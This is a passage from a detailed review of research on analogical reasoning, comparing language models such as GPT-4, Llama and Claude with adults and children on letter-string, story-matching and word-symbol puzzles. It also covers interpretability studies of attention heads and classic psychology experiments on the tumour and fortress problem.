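Lewis and Mitchell first noticed a bias in the story data that Webb and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 had chosen correctly for 16 of the 18 stories (89%) when the correct match came first, but for only 11 (61%) when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell's own run, shown in the table, gave higher scores but a gap almost as large. The order should not matter to a solver that matches stories by their causes, and it made no difference to people. Even so, GPT-4 did no worse than people on average in that run, scoring 86% overall compared with their 78%.

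The correct match also had an unintended advantage in many of the problems, because it followed the source story sentence by sentence while the wrong match told its events in a different order. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct matches to remove this resemblance. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's drop amounts to five answers out of 36, too few to show that paraphrasing hurts models more than people.

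Inani and colleagues provide better evidence that surface wording reveals the correct answer. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to convert each story into a list of numbers, and measured which candidate's list was closer to the source's. The procedure has no step for comparing what caused what, yet it picked the correct match in 78% of the problems, the same score as Lewis and Mitchell's human participants. A good score on these 18 stories therefore does not prove that a solver has compared their causes.

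Inani and colleagues also gave the original stories to newer models, listing the correct match first in half of the trials. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 85%, matching the students in the original experiment, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82%. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories, they scored 92% and 89%. Because these figures average over both orders, they do not show whether the newer models still favoured the first answer. Of the four models tested, only the small GPT-4o-mini reliably did worse on the stories that people also found hard, and only without hints.

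### The dispute over counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to the experiments with shuffled alphabets. (Counterfactual tasks are familiar tasks with one convention changed, here the order of the alphabet.) They argued that solving these puzzles requires both seeing the analogy and working out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that period were known to be bad at counting.

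They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short computer programs. Given the puzzle about k w b f, it wrote a program to look up each letter's position, although the prompt had not mentioned programs or positions. Programmers usually count from zero, so q a h v became 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m became 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 then stated the rule that the last position goes up by two and ran a second program to apply it to the target, producing k w b t.

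With this help, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles, a rate that did not differ reliably from that of the 196 people who took them. It failed nine of the ten puzzles that required extending a run of letters by a larger step. It ran a program to measure the step only in the one it solved, and assumed a step of one in the rest.

The published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), adds three checks. GPT-4 without programs solved 21.7% of the puzzles, and the version that could run programs solved 22.5% when told not to, so the higher score with programs came from the programs themselves. GPT-4 did slightly better when it wrote out its reasoning in words, but still scored well below people. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time on pairs at most two places apart.

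They also looked at the wrong answers. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w. This sorts the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but it also swaps the second and fourth letters. Sorting turns h r q a j into j r q a h, while swapping turns it into h a q r j. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found among people's errors.

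GPT-4's training data could have included the puzzles, which Hodel and West had posted a few months before the data ended. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a new shuffled alphabet, and the results hardly changed.

Lewis and Mitchell disagreed, replying that a solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet, not know that b is its sixth letter. They had created the variants to test that understanding. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter strings, so a solution that subtracts one position from another goes against the purpose of the puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell also noted that running programs helped less when the task was to sort a string or repair a broken sequence, and that Webb and colleagues had not tried the symbol alphabets.

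Each side's explanation fits some of the puzzles better than others. With a step of two, as in the worked example, the solver has to count. With a step of one, recognizing neighbours is enough, and GPT-4 could almost always name a letter's neighbour. But to discover the rule, a solver has to notice that two given letters are neighbours, which is a different task from naming the letter after v. GPT-4's result of 10.8% suggests that it had trouble noticing this. The comparison with and without programs is strong evidence that GPT-4 could handle the analogy once it had the positions.

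The programs may have done more than count, however. They turned an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into an ordinary one about numbers, and the training data must contain many puzzles of that kind. Webb and colleagues accept this, but reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. That is a fair description of what analogy is for, and GPT-4 chose the translation itself. But the result shows what GPT-4 could do with a tool, and Lewis and Mitchell were testing it without one. Counting also cannot explain why GPT-4 had trouble when the blank was moved, or why it preferred the first of two stories.

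### Children on the same puzzles

If unfamiliar letters by themselves make a puzzle harder, children should struggle with them too. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave short letter-string puzzles to 42 Dutch schoolchildren aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Each attempted five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the same five in Greek letters and the same five in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols beginning * @ % ! ^. The children were told that the strange characters were a secret code. In an easy symbol puzzle, * @ changes to * %, so ~ $ should change to ~ followed by the symbol after $ in the invented alphabet.

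| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children on puzzles in the Latin alphabet and much worse on puzzles that used symbols. The children's performance, like the adults', was about the same across all three character sets.

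Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could find the letters one and two places before and after a given letter. The results only partly support the counting explanation. All the models did worse at two places than at one, which may explain their trouble with puzzles that needed a step of two. But Claude 3.5 was good at finding neighbours in all three alphabets, and its analogies still got worse from one alphabet to the next. In another test, of single rules, every model could repeat a symbol, which requires no knowledge of the order, but had trouble going backwards or two places forwards among the symbols.

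People and models also made different mistakes. If d e changes to d f f, most people change g h to g i i. A literal answer copies the new letters, giving g f f. Stevenson and colleagues found no literal answers among the adults or the children, but literal answers made up between 5% and 21% of the models' answers. The children's mistakes were usually further from the expected string than the models' were. For example, three children answered just "m m" to a puzzle whose answer has four letters.

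Two details of the experiment make the models' failure less general than it looks. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models could not write out intermediate steps. The order of the symbols also mattered. Computers store every character under a standard number, and the invented alphabet did not follow that numbering. In a smaller follow-up that arranged the symbols by number, Claude 3.5 rose from 40% to 72%, the same as its score in Greek, while GPT-4o stayed at 60%. Claude may have learned the standard order from its training data, which made a different order harder to use. The children had not learned any order for these symbols, so the invented alphabet may have been a harder test for Claude, at least, than for them.

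### Analogies between words and symbols

Letter-string puzzles don't involve the meanings of words, and programs built to solve them, such as Copycat, cannot handle those meanings. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) designed puzzles in which the meaning of a word determines a string of symbols. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, "oval" should go with c c, because capital letters mark the regular shape and small letters mark its stretched version. The researchers tested several models and 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University.

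On the basic puzzles, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B did not differ reliably from the students. Musker and colleagues then changed the puzzles in ways that show how the solvers reached their answers:

- When they listed the same examples in a different order, the students did as well as before, but all three models did much worse.
- When they removed the words, so that only the symbol pattern remained, GPT-4 and the students both got about 90%.
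- When they put unrelated words in front of the same symbols ("banana", "fireplace", "bean", "plug"), the students lost about 15 percentage points compared with the basic puzzles, while GPT-4 lost about 60 and Claude 3 about 50.

GPT-4 could therefore complete the pattern of symbols, but it did not ignore the words when they meant nothing, whereas the students usually ignored them. The students were fooled only when the words seemed meaningful until the last one, as in "square", "rectangle", "circle", "lime".

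In another variant, the solver also has to use the meanings of words. "Torso" is paired with V, "shirt" with V # V, and "head" with M, and the question is what goes with "hat". The answer is M # M, because a hat covers the head as a shirt covers the torso. Students and Claude 3 got about 70% of these puzzles right, while GPT-4 and Llama got about 35%. Claude 3 and GPT-4 did equally well on the basic puzzles, so the basic score was a poor guide to how a model would do on this variant.

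A second experiment required solvers to pick out the relevant facts about each word. If "horse" goes with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks, then "human" goes with two asterisks, because the number of symbols gives the number of legs, which the puzzle never mentions, and asterisks stand for mammals. The best model matched the students in every condition, and beat them when the rule combined two properties. Solvers had to choose how to describe each word, a step that the Structure-Mapping Engine leaves to its users. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that models succeed only when someone has already described the situation for them.

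Musker and colleagues conclude that language models show one possible way of solving such analogies, but probably not the way people solve them. The first experiment supports this well, because the meaningless words and the order of the examples affected the models far more than the students.

### Reasoning models

All of these experiments used models that predate the spread of reasoning models. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later research, and said that quick answers to simple prompts were the better test of analogy. Papers from 2026 still rely on the older results. Donvito and Lieto describe the letter-string evidence using GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) cites Webb and colleagues for the models' success and Lewis and Mitchell for doubts about that success. Neither paper cites a retest of reasoning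 models on the shuffled alphabets, the moved blanks or the reordered stories.

The closest available test used different puzzles. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, on text versions of Raven-style matrices. On a standard set, o3-mini scored 86.6% and R1 scored 80.6%. A harder set had longer rows, a wider range of values, and simulated uncertainty about what each cell contained. On that set, o3-mini scored 17.0% and R1 scored 23.2%, not far above guessing, although o3-mini wrote 3.4 times as much working as on the standard set.

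This shows that writing out their reasoning did not make early reasoning models robust to every change in a puzzle. It does not settle the older dispute, because the changes to the matrices made them harder, whereas Lewis and Mitchell had tried to change a puzzle's form without changing its difficulty. Both models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

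A retest with a reasoning model could address the counting argument, because such a model can number the letters of a shuffled alphabet in its reasoning, without running a program. If it then solved the puzzles as well as people do, that would support Webb and colleagues' view that looking up positions was the obstacle. Testing the same model with its reasoning turned off would show whether the weakness that Lewis and Mitchell found remains. The retest would also need new alphabets and stories, because the originals have been online for years and may now be in the training data.

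## What happens inside a language model when it solves an analogy

A score cannot show whether a solver compared relations or wording, because a solver could often answer the story puzzles by matching similar wording alone. Some researchers have therefore examined the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. This requires a model with published parameters, so they have mostly studied small and medium-sized models.

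### Attention heads and two ways of studying them

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to each list. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads in each.

A head computes three shorter lists for each position, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value the head brings to the current position.

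Training shapes what each head does. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, cites research on the older model BERT in which some heads linked verbs to their direct objects and others linked prepositions to theirs. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes another common type, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie and the latest word is "Marie", an induction head makes "Curie" more likely to come next.

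To find out what information a model's internal activity contains, researchers can record the numbers at one layer while the model works through many problems. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of each problem, such as the rule it follows, from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the numbers contain that information, but the model may not be using it.

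Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes. In patching, they run the model on two problems and copy some of the numbers it computes in one run into the other. In ablation, they disable a component. Unlike a probe, these methods can show that a component affects the answer.

### Three stages in a simple pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used both methods to study how Llama-3.1 70B completes patterns of meaningless word fragments. The group included Taylor Webb, who had argued from test scores that GPT-3 could reason by analogy. In this problem, the model sees two finished examples and has to complete a third:

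iac ilege iac
ptest yi ptest
ks ixe …

The answer is ks, because the third item repeats the first. Yang and colleagues call this the ABA rule. Under the ABB rule, the third item repeats the second. They drew the fragments at random, so the model could not rely on having seen them together in training. It got 95% of the problems right, and Yang and colleagues propose that it did so in three stages:

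1. Turning items into variables. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" act at the third item of each finished example. At the second iac, the query matches the key of the first iac. The value that the head brings back mainly records where the match was, not which fragment it was. The result is nearly the same for iac and ptest, and amounts to "same as the first item", or A.
2. Predicting the next variable. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" act at the end of the text, where the answer is due. They draw on the third item of each finished example, where the first stage has left an A, and predict another A.
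3. Turning the variable back into an item. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the item that fills role A in the unfinished example, and copy it. That item is ks.

To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues rearranged the same fragments into an ABB problem:

ilege iac iac
yi ptest ptest
ixe ks …

In both problems, the answer is ks and the finished examples end in iac and ptest. The researchers then copied an attention head's output at those two final items from the ABB problem into the ABA problem. If the head carries the fragment, nothing should change, because the fragments at those positions are identical. If it carries the variable, the model should start to treat the ABA problem as an ABB problem and shift towards ixe, which is the wrong answer to both.

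A small number of heads in the early layers had this effect. Patching at the end of the text identified a separate group in the middle layers. For the third stage, the researchers kept the rule and swapped ks with ixe in the unfinished example, which identified later heads that carried the fragment itself. They scored each head by how far patching moved the model's preference:

score = [g(ixe) − g(ks)] − [f(ixe) − f(ks)]

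Here f is the number the model assigns to a candidate answer before patching, and g is the number it assigns after patching. A head can get a positive score even if it doesn't change the final answer by itself.

Yang and colleagues used ablation to test how much the model depended on these heads. When they disabled the heads in order of score, starting with the highest, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. It also fell to zero when they disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, but only after they had removed almost every head in the model.

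They also trained a probe to distinguish ABA from ABB using one set of fragments and tested it on another. It was right 98.6% of the time using the outputs of the first-stage heads and 98.1% using those of the second-stage heads, compared with 50% for guessing. The outputs still contained some information about the particular fragments, so Yang and colleagues think the model carries out only an approximate version of the three stages. Even so, the results are good evidence that the model solved these problems by representing a relation rather than copying remembered text.

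Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the same stages in three families of models and measured how patching affected accuracy. With a single example in the prompt, models got 17% of problems right. Patching in activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised this to 88%. Another version of the paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, adds that second-stage activity still worked when moved between prompts that had no tokens in common. The stages were also already working in models that got most problems wrong, so a model with a low score may still have the mechanism.

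### How general the mechanism is

Yang and colleagues looked for the three kinds of head in 13 models. Nine of them solved the fragment problems almost perfectly when given ten examples, and each of the nine had all three kinds. The other four were versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They did badly and showed little sign of the first stage.

The researchers also gave Llama-3.1 70B problems with letter strings, such as changing w x y to w x z, and with pairs of synonyms or antonyms. They again found the first kind of head mainly in early layers, the second in middle layers and the third in later ones. For letter strings, the model seems to first retrieve the old letter and then change it to its neighbour, using parts of the network other than attention heads.

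However, the model did not always use the same heads. For second-stage heads, the correlation between a head's score on ABA and its score on ABB was 0.54. Between synonyms and antonyms it was −0.63, so the heads that mattered more for one tended to matter less for the other. The model appears to go through similar stages for different analogies without using a single mechanism for all of them.

These letter strings used the ordinary alphabet, so they do not explain why earlier models had trouble with shuffled alphabets. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, offer a possible reason. They found heads that represented a concept such as "antonym" in the same way whether a question was open-ended or multiple-choice, but no equally consistent representation of "previous" and "next". They link this to the trouble models have in applying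 those two concepts more widely. A model could learn what follows k in the usual alphabet without learning a general idea of "next" that also works in a shuffled one.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks only on ABA and ABB patterns to study how the first stage develops. They then replaced a network's internal representation of A with that of B, or the reverse, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

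In one experiment, Li and Webb varied how many tokens always filled the same role during training. All the networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test problems, but they had learned different things. The replacement switched the answer 98% of the time in networks trained with tokens that could all fill either role, but almost never in networks trained with every token kept to one role. The latter networks could succeed by learning which tokens belong in which role, without learning the rule. With a small vocabulary, they failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

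Varied training data mattered more than the design of the network. The replacement worked every time, even in networks without attention heads, provided their training was varied enough. But Li and Webb reproduced only the first of the three stages. Their networks applied the rule to the new example differently from Llama, so there is more than one way to solve even this simple pattern.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, describe another possible mechanism. They trained a small model on facts about two sets of invented entities that had matching relations. The model came to represent the sets in such a way that adding one fixed list of numbers, f, to any member of the first set gave roughly its counterpart in the second:

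target ≈ source + f

If the sets were the solar system and the atom, the same addition would turn the sun into the nucleus and a planet into an electron. The model could then pair entities whose correspondence it had not seen in training. In Google's Gemma-2 models, corresponding entities also moved closer together in the later layers as the correct answer became more probable. Yang and colleagues had found their three stages in Gemma-2 too. Both accounts could be right because the tasks differ, but Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational.

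### Why some word analogies fail

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied analogies that also require knowledge of the world, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to" (George Orwell). They tested Meta's Llama-2-13B, Google's Gemma-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They excluded problems for which the model lacked the relevant facts and those it could answer from "1984 is to" alone. For each model, they then compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones.

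To find the relation, researchers copied the model's activity at a word such as "Austen" into a new prompt. The prompt listed other pairs with their relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and the model had to continue the list. If it wrote "author of", the researchers counted the relation as present. When the model solved the analogy, they could often recover the relation from its activity at "Jane Austen" and "1984" in the middle and upper layers. When it failed, they recovered the relation much less often, although general facts about the author and the book were still present.

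They also blocked the last position in the prompt from drawing on particular words. Blocking "Persuasion" had little effect, while blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" often changed the answer. When the model had solved the analogy incorrectly, blocking the word "as" also changed the answer, which suggested that the relation was not being carried from the first half of the analogy to the second.

Lee and colleagues then tried two ways to fix the failures. They first replaced the opening pair with one from a problem the model had solved, such as another book and its author. If the model still failed, they copied the activity at the pair's second item, the author, to the word "as".

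| Share of failures fixed | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new opening pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, out of the rest | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The researchers conclude that models sometimes fail to extract the relation from the first pair, and sometimes extract it but fail to apply it to the second. The patching result supports this, because patching added only information the model had already computed from the prompt. But the figures probably overstate how well the repair works, because the researchers tried every combination of a layer to copy from and a layer to copy to, and reported the best. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, which makes 2,304 combinations, so the best result will be partly due to luck. The repairs also covered only three relations: authors, composers and official languages.

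Lee and colleagues contrast the models with people, who usually find it easy to apply a relation once they have identified it. They based their claim about people on earlier research and did not give people the same analogies.

### Matching whole stories

The same researchers also gave models a source story and two candidates, one analogous to the source and one that mostly shared its nouns. A model had to choose correctly with the candidates in both orders, so it could not score well by favouring the first.

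Lee and colleagues looked inside the model for pairs of tokens, one from each story, that were each other's closest match. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". They divided the number of these pairs by the number of tokens in the shorter story to get an alignment score. When a model answered correctly, the source story aligned better with the analogous story than with the misleading one, especially in the middle layers. When it failed, the misleading story aligned better in most layers.

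These pairs resemble the one-to-one correspondences in Gentner's theory. But the theory also requires the relations to match, and the score does not measure whether water is related to the house as air is to the lungs. Lee and colleagues did not test whether altering the alignment changes the answer, so the alignment may accompany correct answers without causing them.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe could read from small Llama 3 models with the models' own answers. One task was to find stories that illustrated the same proverb. The other was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". Scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every true match ranked above all the other candidates.

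| Method | Stories | Latin phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a small Llama model | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Asking a small Llama model | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Asking GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Asking Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small models encode the parallels between phrases but cannot use them when answering. A simpler explanation may be that the probe detected which phrases were near each other. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and in the researchers' own control test, ranking candidates by distance alone scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The models did not have these position clues when answering, because the researchers shuffled the candidates to remove them.

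The equal scores on stories are also not strong evidence that probing and asking measure the same ability, because the small Llama models, when asked, ranked a true match above a false one only about half the time, no better than guessing. Opiełka and colleagues found that a model could represent a concept correctly and still answer wrongly, which better supports the general idea that a model can encode more than its answers reveal.

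GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were far better at matching stories, but outside researchers cannot examine their internal activity. Even *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, from November 2026, analysed models with only three to four billion parameters. The models that Yang's, Lee's and McGovern's groups looked inside were also not reasoning models. A reasoning model can write down the relation it finds and use that text to work out the answer, so it may not need to carry the relation from one half of an analogy to the other through internal activity alone.

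## Recalling a useful analogy and applying it to a new problem

The analogy puzzles described so far nearly always give the solver both situations. In ordinary life, a person has only the target problem and has to find a source in memory. As Petersen and colleagues point out, the candidates include everything the person knows, and a useful one may look nothing like the problem. Psychologists have found that people often overlook a source they learned minutes earlier, even though they can apply it once told to.

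### The tumour and the fortress

Much of the evidence comes from studies using one medical problem and one military story. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient will die unless a doctor destroys a stomach tumour, but surgery is impossible. A certain kind of ray will destroy the tumour if it arrives all at once at high intensity, but it will also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through. Weaker rays harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. The students had to work out how the doctor could use the rays to destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue.

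One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. Each ray is harmless to the tissue it passes through, but together they are strong enough to destroy the tumour where they meet. Only two of the 42 people Duncker tested thought of this, both after prompting. More people found it when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays", presumably because particles are easier to imagine dividing.

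In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress in the centre of a country. Many roads radiate from the fortress, but they are all mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he divides it into small groups and sends each down a different road, timed so that they all arrive at once.

The story and the problem correspond as follows:

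| Fortress story (source) | Tumour problem (target) |
|---|---|
| General | Doctor |
| Fortress in the centre of the country | Tumour inside the body |
| Army | Rays |
| A large force on one road sets off the mines | Strong rays along one path destroy healthy tissue |
| One small group cannot take the fortress | One weak ray cannot destroy the tumour |
| Many roads lead to the fortress | Not mentioned |
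| Small groups converge along different roads | For the solver to work out |

Gick and Holyoak suggest how a solver could fill in the last row. The solver might first notice that the fortress is in the middle of the country and the tumour is in the middle of the body, and so pair the country with the body. Keeping the fortress matched with the tumour then leads to the other pairs. The solver next replaces each item in the general's solution with its partner, so "the general divided his army into small groups" becomes "the doctor divided the rays into weak rays". This solution still needs some adapting, because an army can split up on command but the doctor may need several ray machines.

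The analogy is flawed because the mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around them. A later experimenter corrected the flaw and got much the same results.

In the first experiment, 40 students thought aloud as they worked. Ten had no story, and none of them thought of converging rays. Another ten read the fortress story, were told to use it as a hint, and could reread it. All ten found the solution, although three needed a reminder to look back at the story.

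One of the ten instead credited an advertisement he remembered about expensive light bulbs, in which a company mended broken filaments by aiming lasers through the glass from many angles. Since he had also read the fortress story, nobody can tell which gave him the idea.

The other students read versions of the story with different endings. In one, the general finds a road without mines, and 70% of those readers proposed sending the rays through an open passage such as the oesophagus. In another, he digs a tunnel, and 80% of those readers proposed cutting a passage to the tumour or inserting one, even though the problem rules out surgery. A source story can therefore lead people to a bad solution as well as a good one.

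An analogous story can also narrow people's search for solutions. In a second, larger experiment, students given no story suggested an average of 2.12 solutions other than converging rays, while those given the fortress story suggested 1.17. Of the students given no story, 28% thought of shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress.

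### Knowing the story without using it

In those experiments, the students knew the story was meant to help. Gick and Holyoak then disguised the story as part of a separate memory test. Students studied it, wrote down what they remembered and then tried the tumour problem, some without any hint that the two were connected. In one version, they also memorized two irrelevant stories, one before the fortress story and one after it.

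| What the students had | Share who found converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story, with a hint | 76% of 47 |
| Fortress story from memory, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| The same 17 students, after a hint | 76% |
| Fortress story among two others, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story among two others, with a hint | 92% of 12 |

The hint was only that something the students had read might help, not which story to use or how. It still made a very large difference. Forgetting cannot explain this, because students who memorized three stories remembered about three-quarters of the fortress story whether or not they later got the hint. Of the three students who succeeded without the hint, two gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student in 15 noticed the analogy.

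Most of these groups were small, but later results were similar. Pedone (2001) summarizes the typical success rates as about 10% without the story and 30% with it, with a further 50% succeeding after a hint.

Working on the problem first did not help people notice that the story was relevant either. Another group spent ten minutes on the tumour problem, memorized the fortress story, and returned to the problem. Only 35% then found the solution without a hint. This counts against the popular idea that people stuck on a problem will recognize the answer when they come across it.

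People also do not always transfer a solution they thought of themselves. In a further experiment, 45 students tried to solve the general's problem before the doctor's, and 22 of them came up with dividing the army. Although the instructions suggested using the first problem as a hint for the second, only nine of those 22 then thought of converging rays.

### Why people are reminded of the wrong things

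In Gentner's theory, people judge an analogy by the relations its two sides share. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) tested whether shared relations also bring the right source to mind. Participants read a large set of stories and, later, a second set. Some of the new stories resembled an old one in their characters and events. Others had different characters but the same pattern of cause and effect. Participants wrote down any old story that a new one reminded them of. Participants also rated how well conclusions drawn from one story would apply to the other.

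Surface resemblance mostly determined which stories people remembered, but when they rated how sound the matches were, they relied on shared relations. They were therefore often reminded of stories they would rate as poor analogies. In another experiment, people could use the relations to tell possible matches apart, which shows that they had stored the relations as well as the surface details.

Other research that Gentner and colleagues review supports the same distinction. People who had read a story about a surgeon recalled it during the tumour problem much more often than people who had read about the general recalled theirs, but both groups applied their story equally well once they had it in mind. In mathematics, both experts and beginners often first recalled problems that only looked similar, though experts rejected them faster. But in one experiment with versions of the tumour problem,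 shared structure affected recall about as much as surface resemblance did.

Recalling memories by surface similarity can be a reasonable design, because things that look alike often work alike and checking every memory for matching relations would take far too long. Gentner and colleagues modelled recall as a two-stage computer program called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". The first stage runs a quick, rough search for candidates, and the second compares their structure more carefully to select among them. The program therefore misses any far analogy that the first stage doesn't find.

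### Comparing two stories

How people store a story also affects whether they can recall it later. Someone who memorizes the fortress story for a test may store it as a story about generals and mines. They would more easily connect it to the tumour problem if they stored the underlying principle that a force that would do damage along a single path can be split into parts that converge on the target.

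In 1983, Gick and Holyoak tried to bring out this principle by giving people two stories. In the second, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water on it at once. Participants wrote down how the stories were alike and then attempted the tumour problem. They found the converging-rays solution more often than people who had read only one relevant story, both before and after a hint. Those whose descriptions came closer to the general principle did better. Psychologists call such a general description a schema.

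Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether students benefited from comparing two stories or just from reading two instead of one. Without a hint, 47% of the students who compared the stories solved the tumour problem, against 16% of those who read both without comparing them. After a hint, the totals were 68% and 74%, so comparing the stories seems to have helped students notice the analogy more than apply it. Each group had only 19 students, so these figures are rough.

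The benefit was also easily lost. In a second experiment, students compared two stories and then spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire. Only 11% then solved the problem without a hint, about the rate expected of people who had read no story. After a week, the figure was 7%. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually improved recall after a week, but they needed three stories, detailed questions about what the stories had in common, and a slight rewording of the tumour problem to emphasize the shared feature. Even so, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing examples during learning as the best-established way to get people to transfer a relation to a new problem.

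### GPT-3 and the fortress

Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the tumour problem as well as on the analogy puzzles where it outscored students. Given only the tumour problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation directly into the tumour. When the fortress story preceded the problem in the prompt, it proposed converging rays. Asked to explain the analogy, it correctly paired the general with the doctor, the army with the rays and the dictator in the fortress with the tumour.

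When the researchers added the two irrelevant stories to the prompt, GPT-3 again suggested injecting the tumour. When they told it to consider the earlier stories, it identified the fortress story as the most relevant and went back to proposing converging rays. People in the 1980 experiments had also failed to use the fortress story when it was one of three, and succeeded after a hint.

The resemblance is striking, but it rests on a few transcripts rather than success rates, so it is unclear whether GPT-3 missed the story more or less often than the students did. The students also had to recall the story from memory, while GPT-3 had its full text in the prompt. Webb and colleagues note that GPT-3 kept no record of what it had read. Once the story was no longer in the prompt, GPT-3 returned to its original answer, so it could not build up experience from one problem to the next as a person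 can.

They also tried a problem from research with children. A child has to move gumballs from one bowl to another that is out of reach, using materials such as posterboard, a walking cane and a cardboard tube. In the original experiment, children who first heard about a genie moving jewels between two bottles were more likely to find a solution like the genie's.

GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate procedures that would not have worked, with unnecessary steps and no clear way to move the gumballs across. Yet when the researchers asked it to compare the story with the problem, it identified all the main correspondences. They conclude that GPT-3 lacked physical understanding rather than the ability to match the two situations. That is plausible, and the children also had the advantage of handling real objects. But the result also shows that a correct mapping can be of little use by itself. A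 solver can pair the jewels with the gumballs without knowing that rolled-up posterboard makes a tube, or that the tube has to slope for gumballs to roll down it.

### What a famous problem can still test

Duncker's problem and the fortress story had been in print for decades when GPT-3 was trained, so its training data very probably included both. Gick and Holyoak could ask students whether they already knew the answer and leave out the results of those who said yes, but researchers cannot rely on a model's answer to that question.

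The trials with GPT-3 are still informative because they compare the same model's answers to different prompts. If GPT-3 had only been reproducing the famous answer, it should have given that answer when the prompt contained only the problem. It did not, so the fortress story must have made a difference, but the comparison cannot show how. Texts that discuss the fortress usually discuss the tumour too, and give the solution to both, so the story may have led GPT-3 to reproduce a published answer instead of serving as the source for a new one. Webb and colleagues got similar results with other source stories, which makes this somewhat less likely, but those stories also came from published research.

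The trial with the irrelevant stories is less open to this objection. GPT-3 failed to use the fortress story even though it was in the prompt, and anything the model may have retained from training did not help. It had trouble identifying what was relevant under either explanation.

A newer model might answer "converging rays" to the original problem without the story, in which case adding the story could not improve its performance. To test such a model, researchers would need a problem on a new subject that the model usually fails to solve without a story. They could also change the old problem so that the famous answer is wrong, for example by stating that weak rays have no combined effect where they meet.

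### Finding a match among 200 stories

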